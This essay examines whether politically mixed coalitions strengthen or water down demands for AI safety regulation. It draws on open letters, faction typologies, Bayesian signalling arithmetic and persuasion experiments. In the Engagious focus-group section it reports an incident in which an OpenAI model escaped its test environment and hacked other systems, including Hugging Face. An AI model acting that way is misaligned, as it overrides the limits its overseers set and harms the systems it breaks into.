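# Do ideologically diverse coalitions strengthen or water down demands for AI safety regulation?

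## What a diverse coalition is and what it means to water down a demand

AI safety regulation means binding rules for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, meant to prevent large-scale harm. Since 2023, people who want such rules have published a series of open letters with increasingly mixed signatories. One clear example is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. They include Steve Bannon, once chief strategist in Donald Trump's White House, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

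Some observers took the pairing as a sign that the worry had become serious. A Reuters story carried by The Star, *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025), treated Bannon's signature as evidence that unease may be growing on the populist right. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit which organised its own letter in 2023, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* described "a growing coalition" and disclosed that the institute behind the statement funds Transformer's publisher.

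*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi, who signed the statement, records an argument about it. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official who has since joined OpenAI, thought the statement silly and counterproductive. He complained that any worked-out version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it would take a global body with essentially unchecked power. The writer Scott Alexander answered that people can first declare what they want and make the plans afterwards. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute pointed to child labour, which reformers rightly wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour rules are far easier to carry out. He also said that the "until" clause bothered him, and that he would have kept quiet about a flat "we shouldn't do this ever". Daniel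 Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had assumed that the drafters included that clause to please people like Ball.

Ball did not blame the missing detail on the range of people who signed. The claim that the text is vague because Bannon and Rice both had to accept it needs evidence beyond the vagueness itself.

### What the rules would cover and who fights over them

Most proposals are aimed at "frontier" developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The usual tools are tests before release, published safety plans, reports of serious incidents and legal responsibility for harm. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), negotiators on a Senate draft wanted to go further by putting AI firms under a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and letting the federal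 government block unsafe models. The draft would also preempt state AI laws. Preemption means that a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject, and it matters a great deal in this debate because a state law is often the only one in place.

In the House, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had already produced a draft that would preempt state laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. By mid-September, Congress still had no consensus and the president remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

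The AI safety debate has more than two sides. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, described a range of competing voices and ideologies, and Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, sorted American AI politics into six groups.

The Tech Right consists largely of investors and founders, such as Marc Andreessen and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. They believe regulation entrenches the biggest firms and helps China, and they want one federal law instead of fifty state ones. The AI Safety faction fears catastrophe from advanced systems and wants binding rules for frontier labs now. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces this faction to online forums on rationality and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Its members are split over Anthropic, an AI company that some consider hypocritical and others consider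 the best hope available. The AI Ethics faction, whose leading figures include the researcher Timnit Gebru, cares about bias and other harms that AI already causes, and many of its members resent the attention that speculative dangers get.

Gage also describes two kinds of populist. The AI Populists are on the left, get money from teachers' unions, tech workers and Democratic donors, and focus on who controls AI. The MAGA Populists, including Bannon, distrust the same companies and worry about jobs, children, family and religion. Gage's last group, the Pragmatists, work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

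Most elected Republicans belong to none of the louder camps. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* places them in a pro-business middle that usually sides with the technology's boosters but has no strong convictions about AI and is open to persuasion within limits. Anyone who wants a federal law has to win over some of them, and a statement that pleases both Bannon and Rice may or may not persuade them.

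The factions also use the same words to mean different things. According to the glossary in an earlier edition of the guide, Gage's *The AI Factions*, "safety" means preventing extinction to the AI Safety faction, preventing discrimination to AI Ethics and protecting children to MAGA. The Tech Right sees it as a disguise for regulatory capture, the bending of rules to suit the firms they govern. People who want quite different laws can therefore sign the same statement about "safety".

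### Diverse in what respect?

Ideological diversity is the spread of a coalition's members across the left-right spectrum or between political parties. When only party matters, researchers usually call this partisan or bipartisan diversity. Interest diversity is the spread of members across industries, causes and kinds of organisation, whatever their ideology. Professional diversity is similar, but it describes the range of occupations among individuals on a list.

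A coalition can be diverse in its politics, in the types of organization it includes, or in both. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar gave two examples on a podcast hosted by Grossmann for the Niskanen Center, a think tank. A coalition of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the National Rifle Association would be bipartisan, but both are advocacy groups. A coalition of the ACLU and Sony would combine an advocacy group and a business, but wouldn't necessarily be bipartisan. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence are very diverse in both ways. The Future of Life Institute listed Nobel laureates, business leaders, artists, researchers from the leading AI companies and seven former members of Congress from both parties.

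A coalition can be ideologically diverse on axes other than left and right. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* (2026) proposed populism against institutionalism as the better frame for American arguments about AI. On that axis, Bannon is close to a left-wing populist such as Senator Bernie Sanders. Bannon and Rice, a career member of the foreign policy establishment, are far apart on both axes, which makes their agreement more surprising than one between Bannon and Sanders.

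Most of the statistical research does not measure ideological diversity. Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, studied lobbying coalitions in five European countries and counted them as diverse if they joined different types of interest, such as business associations and campaigning groups. Geoff Lorenz, writing in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, also defined diversity by industries, social causes and other interests. Heaney and Leifeld, in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, did examine partisan diversity, but they studied how much groups contribute to a coalition, not whether it wins. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, measured both organisational and bipartisan diversity and got different results for each. So a finding that "diverse coalitions succeed" may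 have little bearing on a pairing like Bannon and Rice.

### Lists, alliances and what they have to agree on

A signatory list is the set of people and organisations who put their names to a public statement, with no duty to do more. Signatories such as Bannon and Rice need never have spoken to each other. The superintelligence list had reached 71,390 signatures by the institute's count, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. In a working coalition, organisations also share staff, money, lobbying or campaigning for a common aim. The Guardrails Alliance, a political fund that draws on two teachers' unions and on AI industry employees, is closer to a working coalition. Its donors' money went into campaigns against five candidates in the 2026 general election. All five candidates lost, though Gage cautioned that the effect of such money is hard to separate from that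 year's Democratic wave.

An unlikely endorser is a signatory whose known views or interests would lead people to expect opposition or silence. Bannon fits this definition less well than the headlines implied, because he had long attacked the technology companies. The AI company researchers on the list fit it better, because their employers are trying to build what the researchers want prohibited.

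In a transpartisan coalition, committed partisans reach the same demand from different principles. David Dagan, a political scientist, described this in New America's *Tough on Criminal Justice Reform* (2015) as "true believers on each side reaching similar conclusions", and contrasted it with compromise by a moderate centre. AI surveillance provides an example. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that the progressive congressman Greg Casar is looking for common ground with libertarians on the right. Both sides can want limits on the sale of personal data without becoming more moderate.

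A blocking coalition needs to agree only on what to stop, while an enacting coalition must agree on the text of a law and get it passed. In July 2025, Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley opposed a moratorium on state AI laws, as did Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The four did not have to agree on the text of a law to oppose the moratorium.

### A test for vagueness

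A demand can be strong or weak in several ways. Credibility is how far an audience believes that the signatories are sincere and have good grounds. Specificity is how far the demand spells out who must do what, when, under whose authority and with what penalty. Stringency is how much it would constrain those it regulates if carried out. Policy uptake is how far it gets with officials, from attention to a bill or rule, then adoption and enforcement. The institute's earlier letter, of March 2023, got plenty of attention for its call to halt AI training for six months, but Silicon Valley did not heed it, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted.

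Specificity is the easiest of these to check. Each part of a demand earns a point if supporters and opponents would agree on what it refers to. An invented example of a vague demand is "Leaders must act now to make powerful AI safe and accountable." An invented specific demand would require any company that sells AI models in the United States to pay for an outside test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

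| Part | Vague demand | Exact demand |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | "Leaders", of what is unclear | Any company selling AI models in the United States |
| Required act | "Act" | Commission the outside test and file the results |
| Trigger or threshold | "Powerful AI" | Any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations |
| Deadline | "Now" | 60 days before release, from 1 January 2028 |
| Enforcer | None | The Department of Commerce |
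| Penalty | None | A fine of up to 5% of annual revenue |
| Score | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

A member of the AI Safety faction and an AI Populist could both sign the vague version, the first taking "accountable" to mean model tests and the second taking it to mean antitrust cases, but only one of them would be happy with the exact version.

A demand can score high without being strict. The exact demand would still score six if its threshold were 10^30 operations, though it would then bind nobody today. The Statement on Superintelligence scores lower because it gives only an act and a rough threshold, with no addressee, enforcer or penalty, but it would forbid what several leading companies say they are trying to do. How strict it is in practice depends partly on how soon superintelligence arrives. Zvi pointed out that the statement's loudest critics doubt this will happen within a few years. If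 they are right, the ban would barely affect AI development in the meantime.

Dilution is a loss of specificity or stringency that results from widening the coalition. It is hard to show that widening caused the loss, because the text must be compared with what a narrower group would have written. Narrow groups also write vague texts. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter about slowing AI development, and Fortune (2026) found its language careful and "slightly vague", perhaps because of the political climate. The letter's caution would need explaining even if everyone who drafted or signed it came from one industry.

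### Two rival hypotheses

Junk describes a tradeoff that applies to lobbying in general. Groups with different interests find it harder to work together and risk their reputations by doing so, but their alliance can also show policymakers that those interests have reached a consensus. Diverse coalitions could therefore either weaken or strengthen demands for AI safety regulation.

According to the strengthening hypothesis, breadth makes a demand more credible and gives lawmakers of both parties political cover to support it. Broad coalitions should then be more likely than narrow ones to move from getting attention to getting laws adopted, with demands about as specific and stringent. According to the dilution hypothesis, each new kind of member brings objections, and the drafters meet them by deleting whatever caused offence. Demands should then become less specific or less stringent as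 the coalition widens, and they should get press coverage but stall, or pass as laws that require little.

Headlines don't show whether a diverse coalition strengthened or watered down a demand, because it could attract them either way. More useful evidence comes from successive drafts of the demand, comparisons between broad and narrow campaigns on the same issue, and what the resulting laws require. Even with this evidence, a demand's vagueness may be the cause of a coalition's breadth rather than the result. People sign an open letter after it is written, so a vague text may attract a broad range of signatories even if none of them asked to weaken it.

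## Why an unlikely signature can persuade more than a likely one

The strengthening hypothesis has to explain why Bannon's signature matters. The usual explanation is that it is a signal, an act that carries information because people are more likely to do it in some circumstances than in others. Someone who likes regulation will sign a good demand and most of the bad ones, while someone who dislikes regulation will refuse nearly all of them. If an opponent of regulation does sign, one plausible explanation is that the case is unusually strong.

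Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how large this difference can be. Suppose a reader thinks a demand has a 0.30 chance of being sound, meaning that it would do more good than harm. An expected ally signs with probability 0.9 if the demand is sound and 0.6 if it isn't. The chance that the demand is sound and the ally signs is 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the chance that it is unsound and the ally signs is 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.42. The ally's signature therefore raises the reader's estimate that the demand is sound from 0.30 to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or about 0.39. An unlikely endorser signs with probability 0.2 if the demand is sound and 0.04 if it isn't, so that signature raises the estimate from 0.30 to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.028), or about 0.68.

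| | Signs if sound | Signs if unsound | Ratio | Belief after signature | Belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected ally | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Unlikely endorser | 0.2 | 0.04 | 5 | 0.68 | 0.26 |

The probabilities in the example are invented. How much a signature should persuade depends only on the ratio between the endorser's chances of signing a sound demand and an unsound one, so it doesn't matter that the unlikely endorser turns down four sound demands out of five.

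An ally's refusal to sign should alarm the reader, who would learn little from the refusal of a habitual opponent of regulation. If a campaign wins one unlikely endorser but loses one expected ally in the process, the reader's estimate ends up at about 0.35, barely above where it started. A coalition that broadens to the right by alienating its own experts may therefore gain almost no credibility.

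### Why a thousand names can count as two

On these numbers, four allies should persuade about as well as one unlikely endorser, because 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 5. That holds only if the four made up their minds separately. People in one political camp read many of the same articles and trust many of the same experts, so each additional signature from that camp adds less new evidence.

Statisticians have a formula for this. If n people make judgements and the correlation between any two of them is r (0 if they judge independently, 1 if they always agree), the average of their judgements is only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

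effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

With r = 0.5, 1,000 names from one camp count as 1,000 / 500.5, or about 2 independent names. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. If all 71,390 signatories of the superintelligence statement came from one such camp, they would also count as about 2. In the Bayesian example, that is roughly equivalent to endorsements from two allies, which move the reader from 0.30 to 0.49, much less than a single unlikely endorser does.

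If the 1,000 names instead come from ten unrelated camps of 100, each camp counts as about 2 independent signers, for a total of about 20. One person from each camp would already count as 10, so the other 990 names only double the total.

It is generous to assume that people in different camps form their views independently. If the correlation between them is 0.1 instead of zero, the 1,000 names count as about 7. Some correlation is hard to avoid in AI policy because Republicans and Democrats watch the same product launches and hear the same few scientists.

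Tens of thousands of signatures can still matter to a politician because they may represent votes, and a vote counts the same however the voter formed their opinion.

### Biased advisers and opposed committees

Political scientists worked out much of this logic long before the open letters about AI. In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), Calvert modelled a rational decision maker relying on imperfect advice and found that such a person should sometimes listen selectively. For example, a sceptical senator who will vote for a rule only if it is more likely than not to be sound has no reason to ask the ally. On the numbers above, the ally's signature would raise the senator's belief to 0.39 and a refusal would lower it to 0.10, so the senator would vote no either way, whereas the unlikely endorser's signature would change the vote.

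*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy. When an adviser with a known bias makes an unexpected recommendation, it can alert a leader to dangers in a proposal in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation can't. This is a little uncomfortable for AI campaigners, because it implies that a senator who ignores a letter from the AI Safety faction and waits to hear from a trusted opponent of regulation may be behaving reasonably.

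Calvert's problem is how to use advice from a biased source. In 1989, Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel asked what a legislature can learn from two committee members with opposite biases. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017) set out a version of Gilligan and Krehbiel's model in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*. The best policy is a point on a line from 0 to 1. Both committee members know where it is, but the legislature doesn't. One member wants a policy higher than the best one by an amount b, and the other wants one lower by the same amount.

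In Gilligan and Krehbiel's solution, the legislature believes the two members if their reports match and otherwise picks the midpoint, 0.5. When the best policy is far from the midpoint, both members would strongly dislike that outcome, so neither dares to exaggerate and the legislature learns the truth. When the best policy lies within 2b of the midpoint, the threat is too weak to keep them honest, and the legislature learns only that the best policy is in that range. Honest reports are possible only below 0.3 and above 0.7 when b = 0.1, and only below 0.1 and above 0.9 when b = 0.2. The legislature's expected loss is 16b³/3, so doubling the bias makes it eight times as large.

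Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2001 that the legislature could in principle learn the whole truth by responding more cleverly when reports differ. Whether or not it does, agreement between opponents is informative because each could have exposed a false report by the other.

Two opposed advisers are not always better than one, though. Epstein (1998), in *Partisan and Bipartisan Signaling in Congress*, proved that Gilligan and Krehbiel's solution fails if the two members aren't equally far from the legislature. He also found that bipartisan signals are better than a single signaller's when the parties' differences over the policy are small or the uncertainty is large. AI regulation easily meets the uncertainty condition. The size of the differences depends on the question, and there is no reason to think that Bannon and Rice are equally far from the median senator.

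Battaglini and colleagues then tested the model with 320 students in Hong Kong, who in the main sessions played 30 rounds for money as advisers and legislators. Advisers with more extreme biases conveyed less information, as Gilligan and Krehbiel had predicted. But legislators who heard from two opposed advisers did not do statistically significantly better than those who heard from one. The researchers attributed this to a "confusion effect". Legislators with one adviser tended to follow the advice, which was biased but still useful, while those who received two conflicting reports tended to disregard both.

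The result may not carry over to more complex problems. Battaglini and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Lai, Lim and Wang in which two advisers did help once the policy had more than one dimension. Still, the first result suggests that if coalition members sign one text and then explain it to Congress in incompatible ways, lawmakers might disregard all of their explanations.

### What happened with newspapers and climate change

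Newspaper endorsements let researchers test this with real voters. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, assumed that a newspaper has a rough idea of which presidential candidate is better and endorses the Democrat only if the evidence is strong enough, with right-leaning papers requiring stronger evidence. Their equations imply that the effect of a given paper's endorsement on readers should be inversely proportional to its probability. Nieman Lab reported their estimate that the *New York Times* had a 10% chance of endorsing George W. Bush in 2000. By that formula, its endorsement of Bush would have moved readers nine times as far as its endorsement of Al Gore.

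Knight and Chiang compared the preferences of 32,014 people surveyed during the 2000 and 2004 campaigns before and after their newspaper endorsed a candidate. Expected endorsements changed the preferences of fewer than 1% of voters and surprising ones up to 3%, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election, study shows* (2008). Extremely biased papers had little or no influence when they backed their usual side. These results fit well with the theory that unlikely endorsements persuade more, but even the surprising ones didn't change most voters' preferences.

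Climate change provides the closest parallel to a Republican signature on a demand for regulation. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs, two political scientists, summarised their experiment in The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018). They recruited 1,338 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave everyone an article in which a Republican politician cast doubt on climate science. One group read only the article, while the others also read a correction attributed to scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

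The Republican correction worked best on Republicans and independents. It was up to 15% more effective than the same information from scientists at changing how serious they thought climate change was. Shared identity, rather than surprise, might explain the effect on Republicans, but it can't explain why Democrats also agreed more with a Republican's correction than with a Democrat's. In UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, Benegal and Scruggs suggested that Republicans who say such things are persuasive because they are risking something.

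Republicans made up only a fifth of the sample, or fewer than 70 people per version on average, so the evidence on them is weaker than the total sample size suggests. In a pilot with 970 people, Republicans who read a correction from Republicans scored 1.2 points higher on a ten-point scale of belief that climate change exists than those who read no correction. The difference was 0.8 points for corrections from scientists and 0.1 for corrections from Democrats. But the pilot used different quotations for each source, so the wording could explain some of the gap.

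Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, tested whether the source of an appeal for climate action changes its effect. They gave 1,850 people one of ten versions. The appeal stressed either the environment or national security, and each of these two texts was attributed, with the same wording, to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military leaders, climate scientists or an unnamed group. Among Republicans, attributing the environmental appeal to Republican leaders rather than an unnamed group raised belief that climate change threatens the environment by 0.50 on a five-point scale and support for clean energy laws by 0.51 on a seven-point scale. When the same appeal came from Democratic leaders, Republicans' belief that human-caused climate change is a hoax rose by 0.60 points. Scientists, the most predictable messengers,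 had little positive effect, and attributing the security appeal to them reduced support for the laws across the whole sample.

I̶t is easy to make too much of this.

Bolsen and colleagues used one-tailed tests with a 10% threshold and applied them to effects in either direction. Fourteen of their 56 comparisons among Republicans met that threshold, and chance alone would produce about 11. The backlash against Democratic leaders appeared in only one of the two appeals.

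Ejelöv, Hansla and Nilsson (2022), in *Can Unexpected Support Promote Environmental Policy Acceptability?*, studied unexpected support from whole groups. They told American liberals and conservatives that either about a quarter or about three quarters of one camp accepted a policy. In the first experiment, 268 people considered a 10% rise in the price of polluting energy. Strong liberals liked it 0.44 standard deviations more when told that conservatives accepted it than when told that liberals did. In the second, 660 people considered a ban on new oil pipelines, and that effect shrank to 0.25 standard deviations and could have been chance. Strong conservatives liked the ban 0.46 standard deviations less when told about liberal support than when told about conservative support.

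These results fit the signalling argument, because conservative support for a green policy is more surprising than liberal support and did better with both audiences, though not always reliably. But when the researchers tested a policy that made fracking easier, liberal support failed to win over conservatives. Their explanation for the liberals' reaction to the green policy also differs from the Bayesian one. Liberals seem to have reasoned that if even conservatives accepted the policy, their own side must like it still more, which is a conclusion about what liberals think and has no bearing on whether the policy is any good.

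Other results are discouraging. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a study prompted by COVID-19 misinformation, reached the conclusion in its title. Joshua Berry's Oxford master's thesis tested whether cues from party elites shift Americans' views on regulating online speech, a subject closer to AI regulation than climate change is, and found no consistent effect.

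Nearly all of these experiments measure public opinion, but bills depend on lawmakers and their staff. LaPira (2013), in *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress*, put congressional staffers through a simulation of health policy lobbying and found that they prioritized issues raised by credible coalitions. This suggests that staffers consider who is raising an issue, though a credible coalition need not be a surprising one.

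### The missing experiment on AI

No survey experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether the same demand for AI regulation persuades more people when it comes from an unlikely endorser. Several tested similar questions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested messages on 1,063 people, but it varied the theme rather than the messenger.

In that paper (2025), risks to jobs and children were the best themes for mobilising people, and extinction was the worst. For the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, pollsters showed voters quotations from Sam Altman of OpenAI and other public figures without naming the speakers, to avoid biasing the answers. A trial registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which ran from August to November 2026, varied which part of their identity people thought about before they divided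 $100 among four organisations.

A proper test would need a design like that of *Is it the Message or the Messenger?* (Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst, 2023), which separated the effect of what political leaders say about immigration from the effect of who says it.

The nearest thing to evidence comes from focus groups. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions on dials. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. If the signalling argument is right, their warnings should be especially credible because they are about their own products. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

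For the second round, the firm replaced the three executives with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI platform Hugging Face. That had a "sizable persuasive effect", perhaps because an incident has no motives for a sceptic to question. The groups were small, people weren't randomly assigned to scripts, and the content changed along with the messenger, so we can't conclude much from the comparison. Still, it is a reason not to assume that testimony against interest will work on conservatives.

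### How the signal can fail

Engagious did not establish why conservatives were not persuaded by the executives. They may have suspected a private reason, such as a wish for rules that would burden smaller rivals, and even a small suspicion of this kind can greatly weaken a surprising signature. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the unlikely endorser in the earlier example has a hidden motive and would sign regardless. The signature then raises the reader's confidence in the demand to only 0.47 instead of 0.68. The same suspicion about the expected ally lowers the figure only from 0.39 to 0.38. A surprising signature is persuasive because the endorser so rarely signs a bad demand, and any other explanation for signing weakens that evidence.

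A signature is supposed to be more believable when the signer stands to lose something by giving it. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost a primary in 2010 after he called for action on climate change, and voters had little reason to doubt that he meant it. Signing an open letter is usually much less risky. Bannon holds no elected office that he could lose by signing. The AI company researchers who signed alongside him took a more obvious risk, although most readers have never heard of them.

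Press releases also leave out the people who refused to sign, so a single famous name from the other side deserves less weight than it tends to get. Suppose organisers approach 20 unlikely endorsers, who decide independently with the probabilities in the table. Even if the demand is unsound, there is a 56% chance that at least one will sign. A reader who knows that 20 were asked, but learns only that at least one accepted, should put the probability that the demand is sound at 0.43. A reader who knows that exactly one accepted and 19 refused should put it at about 0.06.

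Some signatures make a proposal less persuasive. If a reader thinks a politician is twice as likely to back bad ideas as good ones, that politician's signature should lower the reader's belief that the proposal is good from 0.30 to about 0.18. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) used a model of this sort to explain why negative information about a candidate can strengthen a voter's good opinion of that candidate. A voter who distrusts the source can rationally respond by thinking better of the candidate.

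The same name can win over some people and put off others. According to Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*, a randomised poll by POLITICO and Public First found that the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month more in taxes for a bill that Trump endorsed, while his opponents would give up about $33 a month in savings to resist policies he endorsed. The poll wasn't about AI, but Bannon's name probably divides audiences in a similar way. Whether his signature helps depends on whose votes a campaign still needs, since it may reassure a senator from a conservative state but make a progressive senator suspicious of the text.

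Signatures also persuade less as they become less surprising. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in a 2026 survey that concern about AI is bipartisan. As it becomes known that more Republicans worry about AI, people can infer less from another Republican signature, although it may still help to win votes.

Finally, the strength of the signal depends on what the endorser had to accept. If organisers soften a demand until the unlikely endorser would sign with probability 0.6 when it is sound and 0.4 when it isn't, they are much more likely to get the signature. But the ratio of those probabilities falls from 5 to 1.5, so the signature provides only as much evidence as an ally's would.

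## How a text that everyone will sign gets written

Drafters can get a mixed group to sign a shared text in several ways. They can soften a demand until its opponents will sign, or delete every clause that somebody rejects. They can trade, so that each bloc gets the clauses it cares about and tolerates everyone else's. Or they can choose words that each bloc can read its own way.

Suppose a church, a trade union and an AI safety group want to write a joint demand. The church wants to ban chatbots that flirt with teenagers, the union wants a say over AI in the workplace, and the safety group wants tests for whether models can help make bioweapons. If they delete everything that any of them dislikes, they may be left with only a line about protecting children. If each group accepts the others' demands in exchange for its own, the text includes all three. If they use vague wording, they might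 write that AI companies must answer for the harm they do, which each group can read as support for its own demand.

### Deleting what anyone rejects

Suppose that five blocs are working through a draft of 33 clauses, and any bloc can veto any clause. If each bloc accepts a given clause with probability p, and they all decide independently, the expected number of clauses that survive is

33 × p⁵

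About 19 clauses remain if p = 0.9 (33 × 0.59), but only about 6 if p = 0.7 (33 × 0.17). In the second case, the five blocs would together delete more than four fifths of the draft, even though each likes 70% of it. Adding a sixth bloc with the same tastes would leave about 4 clauses.

These figures probably exaggerate the loss, because real blocs don't decide independently. Almost everyone dislikes chatbots that encourage suicide, and several blocs at once might object to a clause on union rights. If all five blocs judged every clause identically, 23 clauses would survive at p = 0.7 instead of 6. If they judged half the clauses identically and the rest independently, the correlation between any two blocs' decisions would be 0.5 and about 14 clauses would survive.

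When the members of a coalition think more alike, they can agree on a longer text, but an outsider learns less from their agreement. Five blocs whose judgements have a correlation of 0.5 count as fewer than two under the formula for the effective number of independent judgements.

Organisers can also keep more clauses by choosing whom to invite. If they invite only blocs that each accept 98% of the draft, about 30 of the 33 clauses remain. An outsider who sees a union and a church on the list can't easily tell whether unions and churches generally agree or whether the organisers chose ones that did. Before the vote, organisers who know the invited groups well can also leave out any clause that would fail.

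When drafters keep only the points that every signatory accepts, the text can end up as a single sentence. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, initiated by the AI researcher David Krueger and published in May 2023, states that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and the musician Grimes. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* called them a "historic coalition" of AI experts and scholars from fields such as philosophy, law and climate science.

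They stopped at 22 words because they didn't necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the *New York Times* that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He feared that a long list of demands would distract from the warning, whereas the dilution hypothesis is nearly the opposite concern, that demands get dropped.

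The center said it wanted to create common knowledge, meaning that people who worry about extreme risks know that others worry too, and know that the others know it. One sentence can do that without prescribing any action. The statement is no evidence that the signatories could have agreed on a policy, but it would be unfair to call it a failed policy proposal.

### Trading clauses

When each bloc cares a lot about its own clause and only mildly dislikes the others, deleting every disputed clause wastes a chance to make all the blocs better off. Suppose each of five blocs has one clause that is worth 3 points to it and minus half a point to each of the others. If every bloc vetoes anything it dislikes, all five clauses are deleted. If the blocs put all five into one package, each gains 3 points and loses 2, so everyone is better off signing.

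A trade like this doesn't water anything down, because every clause stays as strict as its sponsor wanted. But it gets harder to agree on as the coalition grows. With seven blocs, each gains 3 points and loses 3, so none has a reason to sign. With eight, each loses more than it gains and would rather not sign.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) has something of this structure. The signatories asked every AI lab to immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. Further down, they also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI content, audits, liability for harm, money for safety research, and institutions to handle economic and political disruption. Someone who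 cared about fake videos or unemployment could therefore find something to like in a letter about out-of-control AI.

Three weeks later, the institute published its detailed recommendations in a separate paper, *Policymaking in the Pause*. Separating the two documents helps avoid disagreement, since nobody who signed the letter had to approve the paper. That October, the institute and the youth group Encode Justice published another joint letter, which called for three concrete US policies to address both present harms and emerging threats. Covering both looks like a trade between people worried about current AI and those worried about future AI, although the drafters may have thought that the same policies would help with both.

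When a statement contains many demands, a politician can't tell which ones the signatories would fight for. A senator who passes a labelling rule for AI videos has met one of the demands and can claim to have listened, while the people who signed because of a different one get nothing.

### Choosing words with two meanings

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter by AI company employees, is the best example of careful wording. Its signatories warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun human understanding and control. They asked the US government to support international work on tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

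According to a copy of the signatory list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 533 of the first 1,134 signatories worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta, and 267 signed anonymously. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories a few days later. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi admired the drafting and thought it would be hard to strengthen the letter without losing signatures, or to win more signatures without weakening it. The drafters wrote "pace" instead of "pause" or "slowdown", separated preparing to act from acting, and avoided spelling out the danger of extinction.

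Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. He went through the letter clause by clause and was less impressed. He suspected that the phrase "buy time to address emerging risks" would make readers think of models that break out of their test environments and hack companies, while many signatories were thinking of AI that replaces humanity. Zvi agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous and thought this was the right decision. The claim that the ambiguity was deliberate is his interpretation, not the drafters' account.

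Soares also proposed a stricter replacement, so this is a rare case where we can compare the text with an alternative. The replacement would have warned that society "may need the option to stop" before automated AI research gets out of control. Zvi preferred that wording but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. If so, the drafters gave up some stringency to get more names, which is dilution as defined earlier. But the coalition they were trying to widen was made up of employees of competing AI companies, not Republicans and Democrats.

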